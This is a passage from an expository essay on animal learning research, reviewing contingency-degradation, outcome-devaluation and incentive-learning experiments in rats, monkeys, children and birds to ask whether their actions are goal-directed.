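Hammond acknowledged that his measure's one-second periods are arbitrary. A rat that does nothing for five seconds may not have declined to press five times. Scott adds that the contingency an experimenter programs may not be the one the animal experiences. A rat that pressed at least once every second would never receive the free rewards, so its experience would not change. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, avoid counting non-responses by proposing that animals track how closely their rate of responding and the rate of outcomes rise and fall together.

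A more obvious worry is that the free rewards interfere with pressing. In the example above, the rat's intake quadruples, so it has to spend more time consuming the rewards and becomes less hungry or thirsty as the session goes on. It might press less for those reasons even if it had learned nothing about the contingency.

Balleine and Dickinson (1998) dealt with this by training rats to perform two actions for two different foods, and then giving one of the foods free. Later studies use the same design. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, one lever earned grain pellets and another earned chocolate pellets, in separate daily sessions. The rats then received free pellets of one kind in both sessions. Free chocolate pellets removed the contingency between the chocolate lever and chocolate, but the rats could still get grain only by pressing the other lever.

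| Arrangement | P(the lever's own food given a press) | P(the same food given no press) | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Free food is the same as the earned food | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Free food is different from the earned food | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Free pellets take time to eat and reduce hunger whichever lever is present, so these effects should reduce pressing on both levers. Balleine and Dickinson found that the rats reduced the action whose food had become free but maintained the other. To rule out a dislike of one food as the cause of such a difference, *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model* made chocolate the free food for half of the rats and grain for the other half.

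The control has its own weakness, which is easiest to see in the marmoset version in *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*. Responding earned the monkeys fruit juice with a probability of 0.10, and free juice arrived with a probability of 0.05. When the free juice was a different one, a monkey that kept responding got two kinds of juice instead of one. The monkey may like variety, and after drinking one juice for a while it may find another more rewarding. The difference between the sessions could therefore partly reflect how much the monkey enjoys what it earns, rather than what it has learned about causes.

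Human judgements are some help here, because people can report what they think causes what. Balleine notes in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that changes in contingency affect both people's performance and their ratings of how far an action causes its outcome. Rats' performance may also change because their causal beliefs change, but the human ratings don't establish this.

### Contingency without a causal belief

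Many researchers draw that conclusion. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, take the decline in pressing to indicate that the animal learns an association between action and outcome and updates it. But the belief criterion requires the animal to represent the action as the cause of the outcome, and an animal could adjust to contingency without doing so.

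The negative contingency, in which pressing cancels food, is the easiest case to explain without a causal belief. Food never follows a press, so nothing strengthens the link between the chamber and pressing, while food does strengthen whatever else the rat is doing. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* reports results that fit this explanation. Rats with lesions in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learned to stop pressing when pressing prevented food. When pressing made no difference to the food, they kept pressing at a high rate, although intact rats gradually stopped. Perhaps the damaged rats could still learn from whether food followed their presses, but could not compare this with how often food came anyway. If so, the negative contingency is the less demanding test, and success on it is weak evidence of a causal belief.

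A slightly more elaborate stimulus-response process can handle zero contingency too. Suppose that food strengthens the link between the chamber and pressing only to the extent that it exceeds the average the rat has been getting there, and that getting less than the average weakens the link. Let *u* be the probability of food in a second with a press, *v* the probability in a second without one, and *q* the fraction of seconds in which the rat presses. The average is *qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*, and the average change in the link after a press is proportional to

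*u* − [*qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*] = (1 − *q*)(*u* − *v*)

The last term, *u* − *v*, is the contingency. The link strengthens when the contingency is positive and weakens when it is negative. When free food reduces the contingency to zero, the link stops growing, and forgetting or the effort of pressing can then lower the rate of pressing. This process stores only the strength of one link and a running average, and neither represents pressing as the cause of anything.

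Balleine and Dickinson's control rules out this simple version. Free chocolate would raise the average just as much in the grain session as in the chocolate session, so the two rates of pressing should fall together. But the process can explain the selective result if we add one assumption, that the chamber leads the rat to expect a particular food. Once free chocolate has made the rat expect chocolate, an earned chocolate pellet is no surprise and does little to strengthen pressing, whereas an earned grain pellet still strengthens it. A rat that learned this way would expect food because of the chamber, without representing the food as an effect of pressing.

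Rats' habits may not work this way. Balleine reports that actions lose their sensitivity to contingency with long practice, which suggests that stimulus-response learning in rats tracks contingency rather poorly. If that is right, the test works better in practice than the algebra implies. But researchers often use insensitivity to contingency as one sign that an action has become a habit, so the argument needs an independent way of identifying habits.

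Performance is an uncertain guide to causal knowledge, even in people, who can state what they believe. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes patients who, once the contingency had weakened, no longer acted in line with their knowledge of what their actions did. With a rat, experimenters can observe only performance. Contingency tests can show that an action depends on its causal relation to food, unlike the chicks' approach or the pigeon's pecking. To show that the rat represents that relation, experimenters also have to change how much it wants the food and see whether its lever pressing changes before any further press has earned a pellet.

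## Testing whether the outcome's present value controls the action

A rat that presses a lever because it wants the pellets should press less once it stops wanting them. But the experimenter must measure the pressing without giving the rat any pellets, because devalued pellets may weaken the pressing directly, as the poorer food may have done in the bran-mash experiment. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) therefore devalued the pellets while the lever was absent, then returned the lever and tested the rats without pellets.

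### The 1981 experiments

Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods were sugar and grain, according to Perez and Dickinson, so a rat that pressed for sugar received grain regardless, or the reverse. The foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second.

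The experimenters then took the lever away. They let the rats eat one of the foods and made them ill afterwards, until the rats would no longer eat that food. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing produced no food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

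Two rats both earned sugar by pressing a lever and got grain for free. One later got sick after eating sugar, and the other after eating grain. Neither has pressed the lever since then, and pressing it now produces nothing. If they had been pressing to get sugar, only the rat that got sick after eating sugar has lost its reason to press.

The design deals with several other explanations for the difference:

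- The rats might have learned during the test that pressing now brings something nasty. No pellets arrived, so they could not have. A pure habit theory predicts equal pressing in the two groups, because both formed the connection between lever and press while the earned pellets were still good, and no press had a bad result afterwards.
- Illness might have left the rats weak or less hungry. But both groups had been ill, and both had gone off one of their two foods.
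- The chamber might have come to remind the rats of feeling sick. That should have slowed the control rats as well.
- The rats might have formed a stronger aversion to earned food than to free food. Adams and Dickinson checked this in later tests in which pressing could be relearned for food, and found that the two groups' aversions were of comparable strength.

Earlier experiments, which rewarded presses on a different schedule, had found no effect of devaluation, and even in 1981 some pressing continued after it. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's later recollection that the experimenters suspected the remaining pressing was habit. So the 1981 result was never meant to show that all lever pressing is goal-directed.

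In an extinction test, a rat soon stops pressing because it gets nothing, even if it still values the food, so any effect of devaluation has to appear early. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, 14 rats had an hour to drink their fill of one of two sugary solutions before a nine-minute extinction test with a single lever. They pressed less if the lever had earned the solution they had just been drinking, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first three minutes (p = 0.042), not over the whole nine (p = 0.074). The effect was larger in a companion experiment with both levers present, probably because rats are more sensitive to a difference in value when they can compare two options, and because pressing one lever takes time away from the other. An experimenter who used one lever and averaged over a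 long test could easily miss a real effect.

A rat that stops pressing during extinction may still remember what pressing used to bring. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, notes that devaluing an outcome depresses the response that earned it even after that response has gone unrewarded or has started to earn something else. He considered whether the knowledge fades and then recovers during the several days that devaluation takes, but favoured the view that it survives intact. This is reassuring, because the extinction test would be of little use if it erased the knowledge it is meant to reveal. But it also makes the word "belief" a little awkward. The rat apparently still associates pressing with sugar after its presses have stopped working, which looks more like a memory of what pressing has done than a view about what pressing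 does now.

Experimenters can also prevent new learning without withholding the food. *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* explains that experimenters who work with macaques often train them on many different choices. After a monkey has eaten its fill of one food, no single choice comes up often enough for it to learn from the result. As in the rat experiments, the animal must choose based on what it expects, before it has found out how the food tastes to it now.

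### One test, two criteria

The 1981 result required both a belief and a desire. During the illness phase, the rat learned that sugar pellets are disgusting, but it learned nothing about levers because no lever was present. To press less later, it had to combine this new dislike with something from training that linked the lever or the press to sugar in particular. It would have pressed as before if it knew that pressing brought sugar but was unaffected by sugar's new value, or if it hated sugar but had never registered that it had been working for sugar.

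Researchers treat outcome devaluation as the standard test of goal-directed action, and not just of the desire criterion, because a rat that presses less after sugar is devalued must have linked the lever or the press to sugar. But the rat may represent pressing as the cause of sugar, or it may merely associate the sight of the lever with sugar, and devaluing sugar could reduce pressing in either case. Dickinson and Pérez therefore require the effect of devaluation to work through the relation between the action and the outcome, though it is hard to tell whether it does.

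### The lever as a signal for food

The main rival explanation is that the lever attracted the rat only as a signal for sugar, and stopped attracting the rat once sugar had made it ill.

Colwill and Rescorla describe two versions of this explanation, which they trace to "two-process" theories of the 1960s and 1970s. In both, the rat forms a Pavlovian association between a stimulus, such as the lever, and the food. In one, this association elicits the response directly. In the other, it supplies motivation. The rat presses out of habit, and its expectation of food determines how vigorously it presses. Devaluing the food would weaken the response in either version.

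The worry is realistic, because devaluing food can reduce rats' pawing and gnawing at a lever that merely signals it, particularly if the rat acquires its aversion in the same place where it meets the lever. Experiments have disagreed about this effect, however. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* (Pool, Pauli and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Pavlovian learning in people also changes with the outcome's value, while some does not.

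Adams and Dickinson's second experiment provides some evidence against the Pavlovian explanation, in which the rats responded to the lever or the chamber as a signal for food. Because the two foods alternated within a session, the chamber accompanied both equally, and so did the lever if it was available throughout. On the Pavlovian explanation, an aversion to either food should therefore have reduced responding by about the same amount. But an earned pellet always came just after the rat had touched the lever, while a free pellet could come when the rat was in a far corner. A close view of the lever would have predicted the earned food better than the free food, so the experiment does not rule out the Pavlovian explanation.

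### Two actions and two foods

In 1985 the two researchers who had set out the rival explanation used a design that has since become common. They trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness. In an extinction test with both actions available, the rats performed the action that had earned the devalued food less than the other. Each rat acts as its own control, because its hunger, its recovery from the illness and the chamber are the same whichever action it chooses. None of these factors can therefore explain why it favours one action.

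Later experiments often use satiety instead of illness. Because a meal lowers hunger generally, these experiments need a second food. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, describe the usual procedure. Rats learn about two levers in separate sessions, one for food pellets and one for a sugar solution. They then eat or drink as much as they like of one of these, and are given both levers together for the first time in the extinction test. They press more on the lever for the outcome they have not just had.

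This design is worse at ruling out the Pavlovian explanation than at ruling out explanations based on hunger or illness. A lever and a chain are different objects, as are two levers on different sides of a chamber. Each is paired with its own food throughout training, so each could become a signal for that food and attract the rat less when the food loses its value. Rats could therefore favour one lever over another without representing what pressing either one does.

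A computer model that Mannella and colleagues built shows that this rival explanation is plausible. In the model, the sight of a lever activates a representation of its food, along with a value that depends on whether the simulated rat is sated on that food. That value influences which goal the rat selects, which in turn influences its action. The model reproduces the ordinary devaluation result and the effects of several kinds of brain damage. It also includes learned links between actions and their outcomes, so it is not purely Pavlovian. But the food's present value still comes from the sight of the lever, as the rival explanation requires.

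### One object, two directions

An experimenter can remove the difference between the objects by using a single object for both actions. Dickinson and colleagues did this in 1996 with a pole that rats could push left or right. Each direction earned a different food. When the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. The pole had been paired with both foods, so a loss of attraction to it should have reduced pushing in both directions.

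The changed look of the pole once it has moved cannot explain why the rat begins to push left, because the pole starts each push from the same position and the rat sees it displaced to the left only after it has begun to push that way. That view might affect whether the rat completes the push. A critic might have a better objection in that the rat probably stands in a different spot for each kind of push. Perhaps the view from one spot signals a food, and this attracts the rat there. This would explain where the rat stands, but not why it then pushes the pole.

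Studies of brain damage also provide evidence against the Pavlovian explanation. Mannella and colleagues report that rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, still adjust their lever pressing when an outcome loses its value. The same damage prevents devaluation from reducing their responses to Pavlovian signals. If the first effect were an instance of the second, the damage should have abolished both. This argument is not conclusive, because being drawn to a lever may depend on different parts of the brain from the Pavlovian responses in those experiments. Damage to another region, the basolateral amygdala, disrupts both effects, so they evidently depend on some of the same brain processes.

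A third line of evidence comes from varying how food depends on pressing. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 study by Dickinson and colleagues in which two groups of rats learned to press a lever on different schedules, with food arriving at matched rates. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in only one group. The lever should have been about as good a signal for food in both groups, so it is hard to explain the difference by a loss of attraction to the lever. Some doubt remains, because the rats that adjusted to devaluation had also pressed faster in training and may have spent more time near the lever.

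The pole experiment is the most convincing of these results because the Pavlovian explanation has trouble predicting what it found. It tested pole pushing rather than lever pressing, but if rats can push a pole to get its outcome, it would be odd if they could not press a lever for the same reason. The lesion and schedule results suggest that they do.

### Monkeys

Rhodes and Murray (2013) gave rhesus monkeys a test in which, as with the pole, both actions used the same object. Repeatedly tapping a coloured square on a touchscreen produced one food, and keeping a hand on it produced another. The monkeys ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it, and then, in extinction, chose between tapping and holding. Those with intact brains were less likely to choose the action that had produced the food they had just eaten.

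Mere attraction to the square cannot explain this result, because the square looked the same whichever action the monkeys chose. The experiment is therefore better evidence of goal-directed action than many macaque studies, in which the monkey chooses between two objects or pictures, each paired with a different food. In those studies, a monkey that reaches for the banana picture less often after a meal of bananas may find the picture less attractive, just as the rat may find the lever less attractive.

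### Adults

The usual test in humans has the same limitation. In *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain* (2007), Valentin and colleagues taught adults two actions that led to different foods. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, participants then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more, and when tested in extinction, they selectively reduced the action that had produced that food.

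*Devaluation and sequential decisions* used the same design with chocolate milk and tomato juice, pumped through thin tubes that participants held between their lips. The drinks differ in flavour and texture, which helps people tire of one without tiring of the other. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract pictures. One picture led to the food drink with a probability of 0.5 and to fruit tea with a probability of 0.25, while the other never led to the food drink.

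People may give up quickly if nothing happens during an extinction test, so experimenters can keep delivering a drink that has not lost its value. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* reports two replications of a similar task. Participants ate either oranges or chocolate pudding for at least five minutes, until they were really full, eating on average three or four oranges or about two cups of pudding. They then made 75 choices of each type with no chocolate milk or orange juice on offer. On the trials that had previously offered those drinks, both choices led to mint tea with a probability of 0.2. The tea gave participants no reason to prefer either choice, so any preference had to come from what they had learned before the meal.

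These procedures are good at showing that a food's present value influences what people choose, but less good at showing why, since each picture could have become more or less appealing along with the drink it signalled. Most adults could explain what their choices led to, and people surely act on such knowledge sometimes, but the devaluation effect does not itself show that they do.

The brain recordings are also poor evidence about which kind of process controlled people's choices. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex fell for the devalued action in the 2007 experiment. Given the rat lesions, this might suggest that people were responding to the pictures as Pavlovian signals. But Rhodes and Murray found that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex weakened the devaluation effect in monkeys choosing between tapping and holding, when no difference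 between stimuli could guide their choice. The region may function differently in rats and primates, or the areas with the same name may not correspond very closely.

### Children

Klossek and colleagues (2008) used cartoons instead of food to test children between one and four years old. The children touched pictures on a screen to see short clips, and different pictures produced clips from different cartoon series. The experimenters then showed one kind of clip repeatedly until it lost some of its appeal. In a later test, when touching the pictures no longer produced clips, children over about two years old favoured the picture that had produced the other cartoon. Younger children showed no such preference.

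A 2012 follow-up by Klossek and Dickinson suggests that goal-directed action may begin before the age of two. They gave children between one and a half and three years old two training sessions, in case the youngest had needed more time to learn what each action did. The two- and three-year-olds again chose sensibly throughout the test. This time the children aged 18 to 23 months did so too, but only in their first responses.

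In extinction, a weak or fragile effect would be expected to appear only in the first few responses, just as the rats differed only in the first three minutes. The youngest children's original failure therefore probably reflected how much they had learned, or how long they could keep using it, at least as much as an inability to act for an outcome. Their later result is less secure than the older children's because it depends on a small part of each child's performance. The children also chose between different pictures, so the Pavlovian explanation applies to them as it does to the adults.

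### Birds, fish and insects

Clayton and Dickinson (1999) studied scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. The birds stored peanuts and dog kibble in different places, then ate their fill of one food. When they were then allowed to search, they looked mainly where they had hidden the other. The jays must have remembered which food was where, and their search depended on what they wanted at the time. But a place associated with peanuts could attract a bird that wants peanuts, just as a lever associated with sugar could attract a rat. The experimenters did not vary whether searching produced the food, so the jays' behavior meets the desire criterion more clearly than the belief criterion.

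After rainbow trout had learned that a light came shortly before food, Nordgreen and colleagues (2010) devalued the food. Five of the fish then changed their response to the light, which suggests that they had associated the light with the food and not just with a movement. However, the experiment was designed to study Pavlovian learning, so the food followed the light whatever the fish did. It also involved very few animals.

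A response can be sensitive to devaluation without being a goal-directed action. Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught thirsty crickets to associate an odour with water. After a little training, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer responded to the odour, whereas after extended training they responded even when full. This resembles the change from goal-directed action to habit that researchers describe in rats, but the crickets never had to do anything to get the water during training. Because their early response depended on the present value of water, it would have passed a test of the desire criterion, even though there was no action they could have represented as the cause of the water.

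## How an outcome gets its present value

In the devaluation experiments, rats ate a food until they were full of it, or fell ill after eating it, so they could learn from experience that it was no longer worth having. From the late 1980s, Dickinson and his colleagues found that without such experience, a rat can go on acting on a food's old value after its needs have changed. A rat that is no longer hungry has less use for pellets, for example, but it may still act as if they were worth as much as before.

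### Tasting the outcome in the new state

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the first of these experiments, which Dickinson and Dawson published in 1988 and 1989. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for dry food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, by letting them eat freely but restricting their water, and tested their lever pressing in extinction. A thirsty rat has more use for a drink than for dry pellets, so the rats whose lever had earned the sugar solution should have pressed more.

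The rats pressed more when the lever had earned the sugar solution than when it had earned pellets, but only if they had earlier consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, they pressed about equally for either. The experience took place away from the lever and chain, and it worked whether it came before or after training. Drinking the sugar solution while thirsty was enough by itself, but drinking water while thirsty was not. The rats therefore had to learn something about the sugar solution in particular, not just about being thirsty.

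Balleine (1992) found the same pattern when the need weakened instead of changing to a different one. He trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then let some of them eat freely at home before an extinction test. These rats pressed as much as rats that were still hungry, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry, in which case they pressed less than all the others.

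Lopez and colleagues repeated this with thirst, using 32 rats in two small experiments. Every rat learned to press while thirsty, for a flavoured drink that it had already tried either when thirsty or when not. The number of presses in the extinction test, as a percentage of the number in the last training session, was:

| State when the rat first tried the drink | State during the test | Pressing in the test |
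|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the rest. The difference between the 107% and the thirsty groups' figures was not significant, and each group had only eight rats. When pressing earned the drink again, the rats that were not thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their training rates, whatever their earlier experience. So the drink was worth less to them, but those that had never tried it when not thirsty did not press less until they tasted it.

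In another experiment, 24 rats used a lever to get one drink and a chain to get another. They had tried one of the drinks when thirsty and the other when not. After free access to water, they worked less for the drink they had tried when not thirsty. The rats had received both drinks in the same chamber, so the chamber could not explain the difference.

A Pavlovian explanation is usually possible when the lever and the chain are different objects, as they were here, but the need for earlier experience makes it less likely in this case. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, conclude that a change of need alters the motivating effect of Pavlovian signals even if the animal has never had the outcome in the new state. If the rats had pressed the lever only because it signalled a drink, they should therefore have pressed less as soon as they were no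 longer thirsty.

The effect also occurs with outcomes other than food and drink. In a 1979 study by Hendersen and Graham, rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. They kept avoiding it in a cold room, where the lamp would have been welcome, unless they had already experienced its heat in the cold.

Illness works in a similar way. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that making rats ill after they ate a food made them press less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. In the 1981 experiment, the rats kept encountering the food during the illness phase until they refused it, so they had probably already learned that it was disgusting.

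### What incentive learning implies for the criterion

According to the theory of incentive learning, when an animal consumes an outcome, it learns how valuable that outcome is in its current state of need. When it later considers an action that leads to the outcome, it uses the value it learned for the state it is in at that time. If it has never consumed the outcome in that state, it keeps using the value it learned in another state. Dickinson and Dawson called this process incentive learning and traced the idea to Tolman.

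An outcome's value depends on the animal's motivational state. In the table above, rats that had first tried the drink when they were not thirsty still worked for it when thirsty, so they had not simply learned that it was a poor drink. The results also count against Hull's older view that deprivation drives performance directly, since on that view both groups that were not thirsty should have pressed less.

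Rats sometimes seem to adjust without the relevant experience, but they may have gained it during training. Thirsty rats that had learned one action for sugar solution and another for salt water favoured the sugar action at once when they were tested hungry. Rats that are short of water also eat less, so these rats had probably been somewhat hungry during training and had learned what sugar was worth to a hungry rat.

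If the theory is right, hunger is not a desire for food in the sense the criterion requires. The philosopher Patrick Butlin draws this conclusion in *Why Hunger Is Not a Desire* (2017). He distinguishes basic drives such as hunger from desires, partly because incentive learning experiments show that the two influence behaviour differently. A full rat can still want a pellet, in the sense that it assigns the pellet a high value and acts on that value.

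The desire criterion should therefore refer to the value that the agent assigns to the outcome when it acts, which may differ from how much it would enjoy the outcome. Suppose two rats have just filled up on ordinary chow, but both keep pressing a lever for pellets and leave the pellets uneaten. One presses out of habit. The other still assigns pellets the value they had when it was hungry, so its action is goal-directed but rests on an outdated value. Their behavior looks the same, but if each rat first eats some pellets while full and then returns to the lever in extinction, only the second should press less.

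In a devaluation test, letting a rat eat its fill of the food it has been earning allows it to learn that the food is now worth less, because it is still eating that food as its hunger fades. A rat filled up on another food may not learn this, so if it keeps pressing, the result is weak evidence of habit. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) confirmed that eating the pellets while full, between training and test, was enough to reduce pressing, although the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received.

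### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They fitted rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. They gaped in disgust and learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing.

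After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt water. The rats went up to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

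These rats behaved as if they already knew that strong salt water was good, though nothing they had tasted could have taught them that. Dickinson and Dawson's rats, by contrast, had to discover that sugar solution is good for a thirsty rat. The most obvious difference is that approaching the salt lever was a Pavlovian response. It had no effect on whether the salt arrived, and the lever itself was not salty. Dickinson and Balleine had already proposed that needs directly affect responses to Pavlovian signals but affect instrumental actions only through incentive learning.

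*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) adds some evidence that incentive learning and the pull of Pavlovian signals depend on different mechanisms. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, reduce that pull but leave incentive learning intact. Even rats without a cortex respond appropriately to what they have learned about salt the first time they need salt.

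Dayan and Berridge also argue that the rats must have represented what the lever predicted, because a record of how bad things had been when the lever appeared would have kept them away from it. To treat the salt lever differently from the others, they had to connect it with saltiness and saltiness with their new need. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had modelled such changes by adjusting a signal's stored value using a factor that reflects the animal's bodily state. Dayan and Berridge point out that the right factor can be applied only if the animal can tell which outcome is coming. Pavlovian approach can therefore depend on a representation of the outcome and on its value in the current state, but it still fails the belief criterion.

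Another possible explanation for the difference between the two experiments is that salt is a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* suggests that salt may be the only food that changes from punishment to reward depending on need. Because salt deficiency can kill, rats may have evolved a response to it that they do not have to learn. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* cites evidence that rats lacking salt for the first time also work harder at actions associated with salt. If those actions were goal-directed, incentive learning would not always be necessary. But Dickinson re-examined this effect in 1986 and attributed it to a Pavlovian association between the surroundings and salt, not to the rats' knowledge of which action earned salt.

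Timing also differed. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that has pressed a lever for food still has to walk to the food cup and push open a flap. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, argues that bodily needs directly affect the value of things that are about to happen but have much less effect on the value of things a few steps away. Its main evidence comes from Balleine's 1992 experiment. Full rats that had never eaten the pellets when full pressed the lever often but did not go on to open the flap. Hungry rats that had learned to press when they were not hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

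The flap result fits both accounts, because opening the flap is the last step before eating and may also be a Pavlovian response to a place that contains food. A 1995 study offers better evidence. Rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get food, and incentive learning affected the first action more than the second, although both were instrumental. Distance from the outcome therefore seems to matter. The Pavlovian account is still possible, since the action closer to food may also be more open to Pavlovian influence.

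Dayan and Berridge discuss another possibility, which Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005. A full rat might already be able to work out that pellets are worth less now, but be unsure because it has never eaten them when full. Its habit of pressing involves no such uncertainty and so controls its behaviour. Tasting the pellets then removes the uncertainty. If this is right, a full rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit rather than from an outdated desire. The selective result with the lever and chain fits both views, because both predict that a rat will adjust the action whose outcome it has tasted in its current state.

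### Whether value depends on feeling

Consuming an outcome changes its value as a goal. In "Hedonics: The Cognitive–Motivational Interface", a chapter in *Pleasures of the Brain* (2010), Dickinson and Balleine propose that this change comes from how the outcome feels. On their view, hunger and illness alter how pleasant or disgusting a food is when the animal tastes it, and the pleasure or disgust the animal feels fixes the value it later assigns to the food when deciding what to do.

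Dickinson illustrates this with his own experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, later drank too much wine and was sick. When he next wanted something refreshing, he went looking for watermelon and discovered that it disgusted him only when he bit into it. He had already formed the aversion, but it did not affect his plans until he felt it.

There is good evidence that the reaction to the taste matters. The physiologist Michel Cabanac suggested in 1971 that bodily needs change how pleasant things are, and Lopez and colleagues mention later work by Berridge in which hungry rats showed more of the mouth movements that usually accompany tastes they like. Balleine, Garner and Dickinson (1995), in *Instrumental outcome devaluation is attenuated by the anti-emetic ondansetron*, altered the reaction. They made rats averse to two foods, then let the rats taste one again under an anti-nausea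 drug and the other without it. In a later test without the drug, the rats favoured the action that had earned the food retasted under the drug. Both foods had been paired with illness, so the difference must have come from how the rats reacted when they tasted them again.

If Dickinson and Balleine are right, conscious feeling serves to pass information from the processes that regulate the body to those that choose actions. The regulatory processes register that the rat is full or that a food has made it ill, while the processes that choose actions use causal beliefs and the values of outcomes. An animal with only Pavlovian responses and habits would not need conscious feeling, because its bodily states could affect its behaviour directly.

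Butlin argues in the opposite direction, from incentive learning to consciousness. In *Affective Experience and Evidence for Animal Consciousness* (2020), he argues that Dickinson and Balleine's work provides particularly good evidence that rats have conscious feelings, and much better evidence than some well-known studies of animal pain. This is because the work involves a sophisticated system for choosing actions, and because it reveals a contrast between evaluations with similar content, some apparently conscious and some apparently not. A rat that has been ill after eating sugar seems to have an aversion that does not yet affect its lever pressing, but once it tastes the sugar again, it has one that does. Scientists who study human consciousness use similar contrasts, comparing what people can do with information they are aware of and with information they are not.

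Researchers can usually ask people which information is conscious, but they can't ask a rat. The contrast shows that an evaluation becomes available to the rat's goal-directed action after tasting. Concluding that the rat feels this evaluation requires a further inference.

Berridge gives a reason to doubt that step. In *Evolving Concepts* (2018), he distinguishes conscious feelings from unconscious core processes of emotion and motivation, and puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the unconscious kind. The rats' mouth movements do not establish that they feel pleasure, since Grill and Norgren found in 1978 that rats still make them when the brainstem has been cut off from the rest of the brain. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) showed volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty volunteers then poured and drank more of a drink after the happy faces,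 and valued it more, without reporting any change in how they felt. But they drank it straight away and could taste it, so the experiment does not show that an unconscious reaction can set the value that guides later actions.

An unconscious reaction would also explain why the rat has to taste the food, because such a reaction, like a feeling, happens only when the food is in the rat's mouth. The anti-nausea drug could work by weakening that reaction, whether or not the rat feels it. None of the main results therefore favours felt disgust over an unconscious signal with the same effects.

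It isn't hard to specify such a signal. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* presents a model with a drive that depends on how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

value = distance from the ideal before consuming it − distance afterwards

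Suppose that the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful of salt water adds 3. The value of the mouthful is the animal's distance from the ideal before drinking minus its distance afterwards. For an animal already at 10, the value is 0 − 3 = −3. If its level has fallen to 4, the value is 6 − 3 = 3. To produce incentive learning, we only need to add a rule that the animal stores this number when it consumes something and consults it when choosing an action, and the animal doesn't have to feel any part of the calculation.

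This doesn't refute Dickinson and Balleine, because a process that could work without feeling may still involve feeling in rats and people. Dickinson's experience with the watermelon was certainly a feeling, and it is reasonable to think it changed what he wanted. However, the case for feeling in rats assumes that they are similar to people, which the experiments do not test. The evidence that consuming an outcome sets its value is much stronger, and the desire criterion does not require the value to come from a feeling.

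### Acting for a future need

People often act to meet needs they do not yet have. A walker who has just drunk a litre of water may still pack a bottle for the afternoon. Packing the bottle is clearly goal-directed, but it would fail the desire criterion if "present value" meant how much the walker would want a drink now.

Whether other animals can do this is disputed. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they do not currently have. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tested this in *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state* (2007). The researchers fed jays one food until they wanted no more of it, then let them store that food and another. The researchers fed the birds again before they recovered what they had stored.

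One group ate their fill of the same food before storing and before recovery. These birds did best to store the other food, which they wanted both times. The rest ate their fill of one food before storing and the other before recovery. A bird in this group that had just filled up on pine nuts did best to store pine nuts, because it would be tired of the other food by the time of recovery.

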